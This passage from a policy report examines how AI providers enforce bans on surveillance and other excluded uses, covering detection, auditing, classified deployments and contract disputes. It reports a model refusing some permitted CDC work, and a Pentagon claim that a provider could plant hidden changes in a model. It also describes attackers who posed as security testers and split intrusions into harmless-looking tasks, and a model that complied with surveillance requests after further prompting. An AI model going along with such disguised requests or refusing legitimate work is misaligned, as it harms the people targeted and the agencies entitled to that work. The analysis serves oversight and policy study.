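Large customers complicate this approach. A company or agency may send all its employees' requests through one account, which mixes thousands of people's permitted work with perhaps one person's banned work. The provider can ask the customer to attach to each request a code that identifies the employee without naming them. The provider could then follow one analyst's requests over time, or notice that three analysts' routine tasks are parts of the same project. It would still have to infer the purpose from the actions, and could be wrong. An agency that does classified work may not let the provider see the requests at all.

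### The cost to privacy

To judge an account, a provider has to keep its conversations long enough to compare them, and staff sometimes have to read them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how much investigators can learn this way. They quoted a phrase that one group kept using in its instructions, worked out how the group's managers approved content, and counted the roughly 8,400 posts that the group had the model read to imitate one activist. Such close reading seems justified for a group impersonating a real person, but on an innocent user's account it could reveal an illness or a divorce.

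In the example, reviewers would open the accounts of nine innocent people a day if the detector's errors were independent, and 2,000 if they were systematic.

A provider that stores conversations to enforce a ban on surveillance also creates records that a government could use for surveillance. Anthropic says the US government can request the content of conversations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and limited information about a user's identity through national security letters. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 such demands, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts.

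Providers can reduce the loss of privacy. Software can summarize conversations, and staff can read them only if the summary gives a specific reason to. Providers can also delete unflagged conversations early, but a provider that deletes them after 30 days can't connect the steps of a project that takes six months.

### The hackers who said they were testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

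The operators hid their purpose by falsely telling the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

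The lie worked for a while, but the attack was so sustained that Anthropic eventually detected it. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. It notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse.

The case is good evidence that a pattern across many requests can expose a false purpose that individual requests conceal. But this can happen late, and in this case some intrusions had already succeeded. Speed and persistence are imperfect signs of an attack because real testers also automate their work. A provider would still need to see the system owners' permission.

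### Bans on surveillance work

OpenAI and Anthropic have banned users who sought help with surveillance. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) described an operation it called "Peer Review", which appeared to originate in China. Its operators had apparently used, or tried to use, models from OpenAI and another American company in connection with surveillance.

OpenAI announced more bans that October. According to IT Brew (2025), some users had asked ChatGPT to help design tools and write promotional material for large-scale monitoring, such as analysing data gathered from social media. They had not used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself. One user, possibly connecting from China, wanted project plans for a social media monitoring tool, "purportedly for use by a government client". OpenAI could act before any surveillance took place because the user had described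 the project.

Anthropic's September 2026 report, the fullest account so far, covers surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July, including some by state-aligned groups in China and Iran. In these cases, the safeguards performed differently depending on what users asked for.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The model had refused explicit requests to profile people, but the safeguards had let through many requests for surveillance software, which were harder to recognise as attempts at profiling. This software included a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while collecting people's identities from social networks. One unit also used the model to help analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

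Refusals didn't always last, either. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The model refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control". In a related case, the model complied across many sessions without intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and said it was using the findings to develop new ones.

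In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the model to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. One component writes a dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the model remove that component's warrant requirement. Anthropic banned the account, which ended the model's help with the software. But the platform runs on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban didn't stop the surveillance.

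These reports can't show what share of surveillance work the companies catch, because they include only operations the companies found. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Many of the users revealed their purpose. One told the model they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, and others uploaded templates with a heading for leverage over the target. People who expect monitoring can disguise their requests or spread the work across several accounts and providers. OpenAI increasingly saw groups using more than one company's models, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

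Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about a user who had returned to its platform after earlier misuse led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. But each company would have to share information about its users with a competitor, which further reduces those users' privacy.

Foreign security services are also easier to ban than a licensed customer. Anthropic doesn't serve Iran, so it could ban the 16 accounts under its regional policy without deciding what the code was for. With a licensed American intelligence agency, the provider has to judge the use itself. Location records, lists of names and the language of state security don't show a violation by themselves, because the agency's account is expected to contain them.

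### What the ban totals show

The number of banned accounts has grown quickly. Anthropic banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (January 2026 edition), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

That growth is almost no evidence of whether the ban on surveillance is working. The total also includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or connecting from unsupported regions, and Anthropic doesn't break it down by reason. More users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts could each have raised the total. A few hundred bans for surveillance would not noticeably change a total of 11.4 million.

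The figures on appeals are hard to interpret too. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11 percent of appeals but only 0.4 percent of bans. The share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4 percent, because some honest users probably switch to another provider instead of appealing. The 11 percent figure is also a poor estimate of that share, because people who run fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

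### How much providers disclose

The newest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, scored 13 AI developers on what they tell the public (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Five of its 100 indicators concern acceptable use policies, including one on how the company enforces its policy and another on whether it publishes enforcement statistics.

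All 13 companies disclosed which uses they prohibit but were less open about enforcement. Only Anthropic met all five indicators. OpenAI met three, so it missed at least one of the two on enforcement. The average score in this category was 69 percent, well above the average for the whole index. A company can score fairly well here by publishing clear rules, even if it says little about how it enforces them.

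Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI had become less open about enforcement. In the 2024 edition, OpenAI had disclosed that it used reviewers and automated classifiers, and that it might warn, suspend or ban users who repeatedly broke the rules. For 2025, the index quotes a much less detailed disclosure about the o3 model, which can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may violate policy. OpenAI's threat reports contain a good deal of detail about individual cases, but case studies don't show how often the company enforces each rule.

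In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies' average score across all 100 indicators fell to about 41, from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall came from changes to the index, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with 30 percent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The new edition also dropped the indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and let users appeal, both of which are important to anyone banned by mistake.

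The EU's Digital Services Act now requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of its Claude.ai website. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers both its automated detection and reports from users.

To let outsiders judge a particular exclusion, a provider would have to publish separate figures for it: how many accounts its detectors flagged, how many its staff reviewed, how many they found in breach, and how many bans it later reversed. It could also have reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged accounts and publish the number of breaches they found. Because banned uses are rare, the sample would have to be large or focus on accounts doing work similar to the banned use. The reviewers would also have to read the conversations of people nobody suspected of anything.

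## Enforcing an exclusion where the provider cannot see the use

A provider can monitor requests only if they reach servers it runs and the customer lets it read them. Many large customers don't allow this. An intelligence agency usually wants the model on a classified network, and a bank may require the provider to delete every conversation immediately. But the provider usually still has some information about a customer, and Microsoft once cut off a military customer without opening any of its files.

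### What the provider still sees

The table compares five common arrangements. *Weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Setting | What the provider still sees | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Classified network | The contract, the payments, and whatever its cleared staff may pass on | Requests and answers |
| Cloud storage that the customer controls | How much the customer stores, where, and which services it uses | What the files contain |
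| Reseller or integrator | The reseller's total use, and whatever the reseller reports | Who the end users are and what they want |
| Agreement without data retention | Each request as it passes through | Past conversations |
| Downloaded weights | Some of the downloads, and what users choose to publish | Nearly everything else |

When the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own model, the company replied that it had no access to the model on the Pentagon's networks after delivery. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treated this lack of access as undisputed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a safeguard that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't block anything. The court called the usage policy for the Pentagon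 "a purely contractual limit".

Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, since that was its defence. But the government backed away from its claim about access, which makes Anthropic's account more credible. The facts that cleared the company of being a potential saboteur also mean it can't enforce its own bans. The Intercept recalled that Bloomberg had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, and he did not know.

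Anthropic could still train the next version of the model to refuse more surveillance requests, but the Pentagon could decline it. According to a sworn statement summarised in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, a commentary on the case, the cloud company that hosts the model and the Pentagon's security reviewers inspect each new version, and the old one stays in use until the customer accepts the replacement.

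Providers often supply their models to users through other companies. Claude first reached classified systems in late 2024 through a platform run by Palantir, a defence software company, according to Scientific American. Contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. The provider can measure how much a contractor uses the model, but has to rely on the contractor to report who the end users are.

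A provider that agrees not to retain a customer's data can still run a classifier on each request, because its computers must process the text to respond. But the provider loses the history, so an investigator can't look up what an account asked last week or compare three analysts' requests. The provider can recover some of this by keeping numbers instead of text, such as a running count of an account's requests that involved phone location records. Anthropic, for example, has reserved the right to keep its safety classifiers' results under such agreements.

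### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's defence ministry is a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out storage, computing and AI services. After press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft investigated whether the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. The company and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported that the review had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people, or that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

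On 6 August 2025 The Guardian alleged that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had been storing Palestinians' phone calls, millions a day, in a separate area of Azure since 2022. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that leaked Microsoft documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives a figure of up to 8,000 terabytes.

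Microsoft's terms ban using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft's rule is not to read customers' content in this kind of inquiry.

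In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services supported "elements of" The Guardian's report. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not say that the company had proved mass surveillance, but the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that, according to sources, Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service.

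Storage records can't show what a file contains. At about half a megabyte a minute, 8,000 terabytes would hold about 16 billion minutes of phone calls, but the same space could hold drone video or backups. The records became useful because Microsoft could check The Guardian's claims against them. The report implied that the Israeli military was renting a great deal of storage in the Netherlands, along with AI services that could help it process recordings, and Microsoft found both. The emails and messages may have contained stronger evidence, but Microsoft has not published them.

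The May review missed this, even though the storage had reportedly gone on for three years and Microsoft held the records. The reviewers were responding mainly to claims that the products had helped to harm people, and a storage bill can't show whether they had. Staff in Israel may also have told headquarters too little. Globes, an Israeli newspaper, reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough about how the ministry used its systems, and the subsidiary's head left in May 2026. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments.

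The cut-off ended Microsoft's role, but the surveillance probably continued. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after The Guardian published its report, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. It adds that Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. The company also announced tighter reviews before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously. That channel may be the most useful of these measures, because in this case outsiders with inside information told Microsoft where to look.

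### OpenAI's safeguards on a classified network

OpenAI says it can do more to enforce its restrictions on a classified network than Anthropic could. In its post on the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI described a cloud-only deployment, safety software that it runs itself, and cleared staff "in the loop". It said this would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI also criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies, a description that fits Claude Gov.

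Running a model in a cloud doesn't by itself let the provider see how the model is used. Anthropic also delivered its models to a cloud, operated by another company, and still can't read Claude Gov's risk scores. OpenAI has not published who receives the results from its classifiers. If only Pentagon officials do, OpenAI is in much the same position as Anthropic.

If cleared OpenAI staff receive the results, they could notice that an analyst had linked 4,000 phones to names. They would need to read the agency's case file to find out why, and the published terms give them no right to do so. The arrangement offers better assurance on weapons, because OpenAI can know that it has not supplied a model to run on a drone.

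The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, but they neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's claim. Any right to inspect would presumably appear in the "System Oversight" section, which is blacked out. The papers on Google and xAI have no such section, but this is weak evidence that those companies lack oversight rights, because the government has not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

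One clause that the government left visible covers the engineers OpenAI will place with the military. They will help government employees set up and use the system, and may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. These engineers will learn a good deal about what the customer does, but their job is to support the customer rather than check on it. OpenAI's post also mentions safety researchers with security clearances, whose role sounds closer to an inspector's. The company has not disclosed how many there are or what they may look at.

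Clearance can also stop staff from passing on what they learn. An OpenAI researcher who saw a banned search might not be allowed to describe it to the executive who decides whether to suspend the service, unless that executive was cleared for the same material. Microsoft may have had a similar problem in Israel, since it is now reviewing how it oversees clearances.

Under the contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025, the Pentagon may brief the companies on missions, threats and plans for using AI, and their engineers and policy experts take part in simulated exercises. The briefings could warn a provider that the Pentagon is planning something its contract excludes, but the Pentagon decides what goes into them.

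In its companion article, The Intercept asked how freely OpenAI can set its own filters. The disputed contract document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase that OpenAI and the Pentagon say is not in the final agreement.

Some evidence counts against their account. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the papers it received carried a draft label, and on 6 February OpenAI signed a paper accepting a contract version with the same number. Two versions could have shared a number during negotiations, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted the phrase. The agreement of 27 February has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

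A ban could still work if the model rarely refused requests. If 20 of an agency's 10,000 monthly requests served an excluded use and the model refused exactly those, its refusal rate would be only 0.2 percent. But those 20 look like hundreds of permitted requests, so the easiest way to reduce refusals is to train the model to accept both kinds.

The Pentagon's wish for fewer refusals is still understandable. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

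Google has reportedly conceded more than OpenAI. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that more than 580 Google employees had urged the company to refuse such work, arguing that it could not monitor use on networks cut off from the internet. Employees also cited a Pentagon policy against letting outsiders impose controls on its AI systems, SpaceWar reported. If the Pentagon applies that policy to OpenAI, the company may have less control over its filters than "full discretion" suggests.

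### Models that anyone can download

Meta let people download the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, under terms that banned military use and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had used a version with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to switch the model off. Reuters found the project through a paper the researchers had published, and would probably not have noticed it otherwise.

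Within days, Meta announced that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work, and extended the exception to several allies. Until then, the ban had probably restrained American defence companies more than the Chinese army. A large American contractor employs lawyers who read licences, and it has assets that a court can reach. A licence with no technical control behind it can wrongly block the users who pose the least risk.

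Other users may never see the ban, because developers who adapt a published model or build it into an application may release the result under a new licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) examined the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a model passed into an application, the developer dropped the restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence. That figure includes restrictions other than use bans, so it is only a rough guide to how often a ban on surveillance is dropped.

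*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found a similar drift towards permissive licences among models that developers had adapted from other models. Most of this is more likely carelessness than purpose laundering. Dropping a clause doesn't normally cancel the original terms, but a police force that downloads the finished application has no reason to look for them.

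Open models are also reaching classified networks. According to DW, the Pentagon signed deployment agreements in May 2026 with seven companies, including Reflection, a startup that makes open models. An agency with such a model on its own machines could use it for work that another provider's contract excludes, and neither provider would see it.

### What could replace direct monitoring

Providers already limit where their models run, as OpenAI does with its cloud-only rule. The limit is most useful when the provider operates the servers, because it can then withdraw the service. Lawfare observed, in discussing Microsoft's decision, that private companies can use "kill switches" against state surveillance. Anthropic has no such switch for a model it has handed over. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in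 its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, and it would not work on a network without an outside connection.

Another substitute is a log that the customer keeps and an independent auditor reads. Claude Gov's safeguard already records risk scores that Anthropic cannot access, but there is no public evidence that any outside auditor reads them.

The auditor would need to know that nobody had edited the log. Software can make edits detectable with a *hash function*, H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. For each new entry, eₙ, the logging software computes

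hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

where hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. The agency could send the provider the latest fingerprint each day, which would reveal practically nothing about its searches. If someone later deleted the search on the rally, the auditor's recalculated fingerprint would no longer match the one that the provider held.

Web browsers already rely on public logs based on a related principle to expose wrongly issued security certificates. As far as the public record shows, the idea is still only a proposal for AI use on classified networks. A log also can't reveal a search that the software never recorded, so the auditor should compare the number of entries with the computing time the model used.

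Inspectors with security clearances could read material that the provider is not allowed to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with a future ban on certain AI research, and several would also suit a use exclusion. One is to station auditors permanently inside an organisation, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for a regulator, unlike OpenAI's cleared staff, whose employer is paid by the customer.

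A right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which may not refuse, but none ever has. A customer's contract should therefore schedule routine visits, so that an inspection doesn't imply that the customer is suspected of a violation.

Scher also lists signed statements, in which several employees from different divisions attest that no banned work is going on, and protected channels for whistleblowers. One model for these channels is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An intelligence analyst generally can't lawfully take classified files to a newspaper, so an AI contract would have to name someone with a security clearance to receive reports.

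*Hardware attestation* lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the machine records a fingerprint of the software as it loads. When an auditor sends a random number, the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key. The auditor then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number stops the customer from replaying an old answer. An auditor could use this to confirm that an agency was running the agreed model, with its filter and logging switched on.

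The basic technology is in commercial use. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported it since the H100, and cloud companies offer it mainly to assure customers that the cloud's own staff can't read their data. Apple uses it so that an iPhone sends AI requests only to servers running software that Apple has listed publicly. Using it to enforce a provider's use exclusion against a customer, rather than to protect the customer's data from the provider, is still a proposal. So are chips that run only approved models, which Scher's catalogue also includes. Scher warns that some of the mechanisms are not ready for use.

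On a classified network, the agency would also have to let the chip's signed answers leave it, or admit an auditor to check them on site. The answers could show that the machine was keeping a log, but not what the searches were for, so someone with clearance would still have to read the log.

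## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

An inspector who reads an agency's log will discourage banned searches only if the agency expects them to cost more than they are worth. Let g be the agency's gain from a banned use and F the penalty for it. The agency pays F only if someone audits the use (with probability p), the audit recognises it despite its false label (d), and the provider acts on the finding (q). The threat deters the agency if

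p × d × q × F > g

Suppose the gain from a banned use, g, is 1, the penalty, F, is 10, the chance of an audit, p, is 0.2, and the provider always acts on a breach, so q is 1. If auditors recognise 90 percent of relabelled uses, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 1.8, which is more than the gain. If they recognise only 30 percent, the expected penalty is 0.6, which is less than the gain. An agency can therefore accept every audit and still benefit from a banned use if its labels mislead auditors often enough.

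Restoring deterrence at 30 percent would require auditing more than a third of uses or raising the penalty above about 17. Raising the penalty would probably work less well than the formula implies, although it looks cheaper. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

A banned project usually takes many searches, which gives auditors an advantage. If an inspector checks a random 2 percent of an agency's 10,000 monthly searches and 20 of the 10,000 serve domestic surveillance, the inspector has about a 33 percent chance of picking at least one of them. But if the same cover story explains all 20, an inspector who believes it for one search will probably believe it for the others.

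The penalty and the gain also depend on whether an individual or an institution is breaking the ban. An analyst who searches for a former partner risks dismissal for a private benefit, so a modest audit programme may be enough to deter that. If an agency's leaders want the names of protesters, they will not dismiss the analyst who finds them, and the agency risks only the penalties that the provider or a court can impose.

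Nobody knows d, the chance that the inspector catches a falsely justified search, for a real audit programme, but an agency and its inspector could estimate it. They could ask a few trusted analysts to search for invented people and give false reasons, then count how many of these searches the inspector catches without advance warning. If the inspector catches nine out of 30, d is about 0.3. This estimate would be rough, and it would be too high if real violators lie better than the analysts.

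### Auditors and the people they audit

The formula treats the chance of an audit as fixed, but each side can respond to the other. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) modelled this for organisations such as hospitals, which have more record accesses than they can inspect. The auditor first decides how to divide inspections among possible targets and how severely to punish violations. The would-be violator sees that plan and chooses the violation that benefits them most. The auditor therefore has to find the plan with the best outcome given the violator's response.

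Suppose an inspector can audit one of two teams each week, with d at 0.3, q at 1 and F at 10. The location team would gain 2 from a banned search and the document team would gain 0.5. If the inspector picks each team with equal probability, each faces an expected penalty of 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5, which deters the document team but not the location team. If the inspector instead picks the location team with probability 0.75 each week, the expected penalties are 2.25 for the location team and 0.75 for the document team, so both comply. This works even if the teams know the probabilities, as long as they can't tell in advance which team will be audited that week.

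Real problems have many more targets, and the best plan is hard to compute exactly, so Blocki and colleagues designed an algorithm that gets as close to it as the auditor wants. Their model also assumes that punishment harms the auditor, since harsh penalties can make a workplace unpleasant. The same concern applies to AI contracts, because a provider that ends one loses a customer.

Because violators can respond to audits, the auditor has to commit to the plan. Once everybody complies, audits find nothing and look like a waste of money, but if the agency stops paying for them, banned searches become worthwhile again. A contract should therefore fix the number of audits in advance. The auditor should also expect d to fall over time as people learn which explanations succeed, much as police officers learned to type "investigation" when Flock's filter blocked "immigration".

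### What a provider can do about a breach

A warning costs the provider almost nothing and suits a customer that broke the rules by mistake. It adds little to F for a deliberate violator, though it makes a second breach hard to excuse as a misunderstanding.

Suspension stops one account or one kind of use and is easy to reverse, so a provider can suspend service before it has complete proof. Microsoft, for example, disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions and left the rest running. A provider can suspend a service only if it controls the servers or the company that controls them will cooperate.

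Termination is the heaviest penalty, but it stops all the customer's permitted work and ends the provider's income from the contract. A customer may reasonably doubt that the provider would terminate the contract over 20 searches. A threat to suspend location searches for a month could deter more, because the customer would believe it.

Damages are a poor remedy for this kind of breach. A court normally compensates a party for its own loss, and an AI company loses very little when an agency uses its model to identify protesters. The protesters lose much more, but they didn't sign the contract and usually can't sue under it. The contract could set a sum in advance, but American courts won't enforce one that is a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss.

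A contractor to the US government also usually has to keep working during a dispute. A serious enough breach by the government can release the company from this duty, but if it stops work and turns out to be wrong about the breach, it is in default and may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. The government may end most contracts whenever it wants. The company must first take its claim to the contracting officer, who works for the government, and the courts and boards that hear appeals mostly award money.

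Secrecy can stop a case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that if state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defence, the court should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. A provider that learned of a banned search on a classified network could face the same obstacle. Being left in that position might suit a provider that had already stopped work and kept its advance payments, but it would get no ruling that the agency had broken the contract.

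Even a company that has negotiated a right to leave may not be able to use it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. Nobody has tested in court whether the government could use the Act to obtain an AI model without the provider's restrictions.

### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, an Israeli company that makes spyware called Graphite, did stop serving a government. Its terms ban customers from using Graphite against journalists and civil society. In January 2025 WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people, including journalists and activists, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware. One of them was Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage.

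In February, newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy. The Italian government at first denied that anyone had ended it, and then the two sides suspended it. In June, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services reported that the services had suspended and then ended their use of Graphite after the press outcry.

Paragon gave a different account to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. It said it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts when the Italian authorities declined. Italy's intelligence department replied that it had refused because the check would have exposed sensitive operations to a foreign company and damaged its standing with other intelligence services.

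They also disagreed about whether the facts needed further checking. According to the committee, Graphite logs each use on the customer's servers, in a record that Paragon can't see and the customer can't delete. The committee concluded that Italian agencies had lawfully monitored two activists who rescue migrants at sea, but it found no evidence that the agencies had targeted Cancellato. Days later Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published forensic evidence that Graphite had infected the phones of a second Fanpage journalist and another European journalist. It traced both infections to the same Paragon customer, which it did not name.

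The public record doesn't establish that Italy broke the contract. If Paragon's account is right, the company ended the relationship because Italy refused a check, without first proving a violation. Ending a contract on those grounds is sensible for a supplier that can't see how customers use its product, and the contract can explicitly count a refused inspection as a breach. Italy's objection was also reasonable, since few intelligence services would open their files to a foreign vendor. An inspector both sides accepted might have satisfied them.

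Paragon could withstand the consequences of acting because it had other customers and new American owners, and Italy had few ways to hurt it. It also had a reason to act, since its reputation was suffering.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The US Department of War had far more power over Anthropic. Their dispute was about terms, though it is often described as a fight over misuse. No court found that the department had used Claude for either excluded purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

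The fullest account of the negotiations is in the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the department had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms applied, the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

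In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

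Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026 left little room for compromise. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept those terms. If it didn't, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

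Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said "we are very close here". Michael had negotiated for the department and had written the memo justifying the designation.

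### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, each with its own definition of a supply chain risk and its own route to court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: refused to block it |
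| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: against Anthropic, 2–1 |

In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute was aimed at hostile actors and did not let Hegseth forbid military contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated work. The department remained free to buy AI from another supplier.

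She reasoned in part that the government's conduct didn't match its stated fear. Within a few days it had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential, labelled the company a danger, and continued to negotiate with it. Later it discussed using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. The government offered no evidence to explain why it would want to use a model from a company it considered likely to commit sabotage.

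The case in Washington, by contrast, went against Anthropic from the start. The appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, weighing "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights cases. The court described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The split rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies. Defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, MeriTalk reported.

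### The department's case

The department argued that Anthropic's restrictions made Claude unreliable and interfered with command. Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The government dropped that claim in the California case and argued instead that the company could build hidden changes into the next version.

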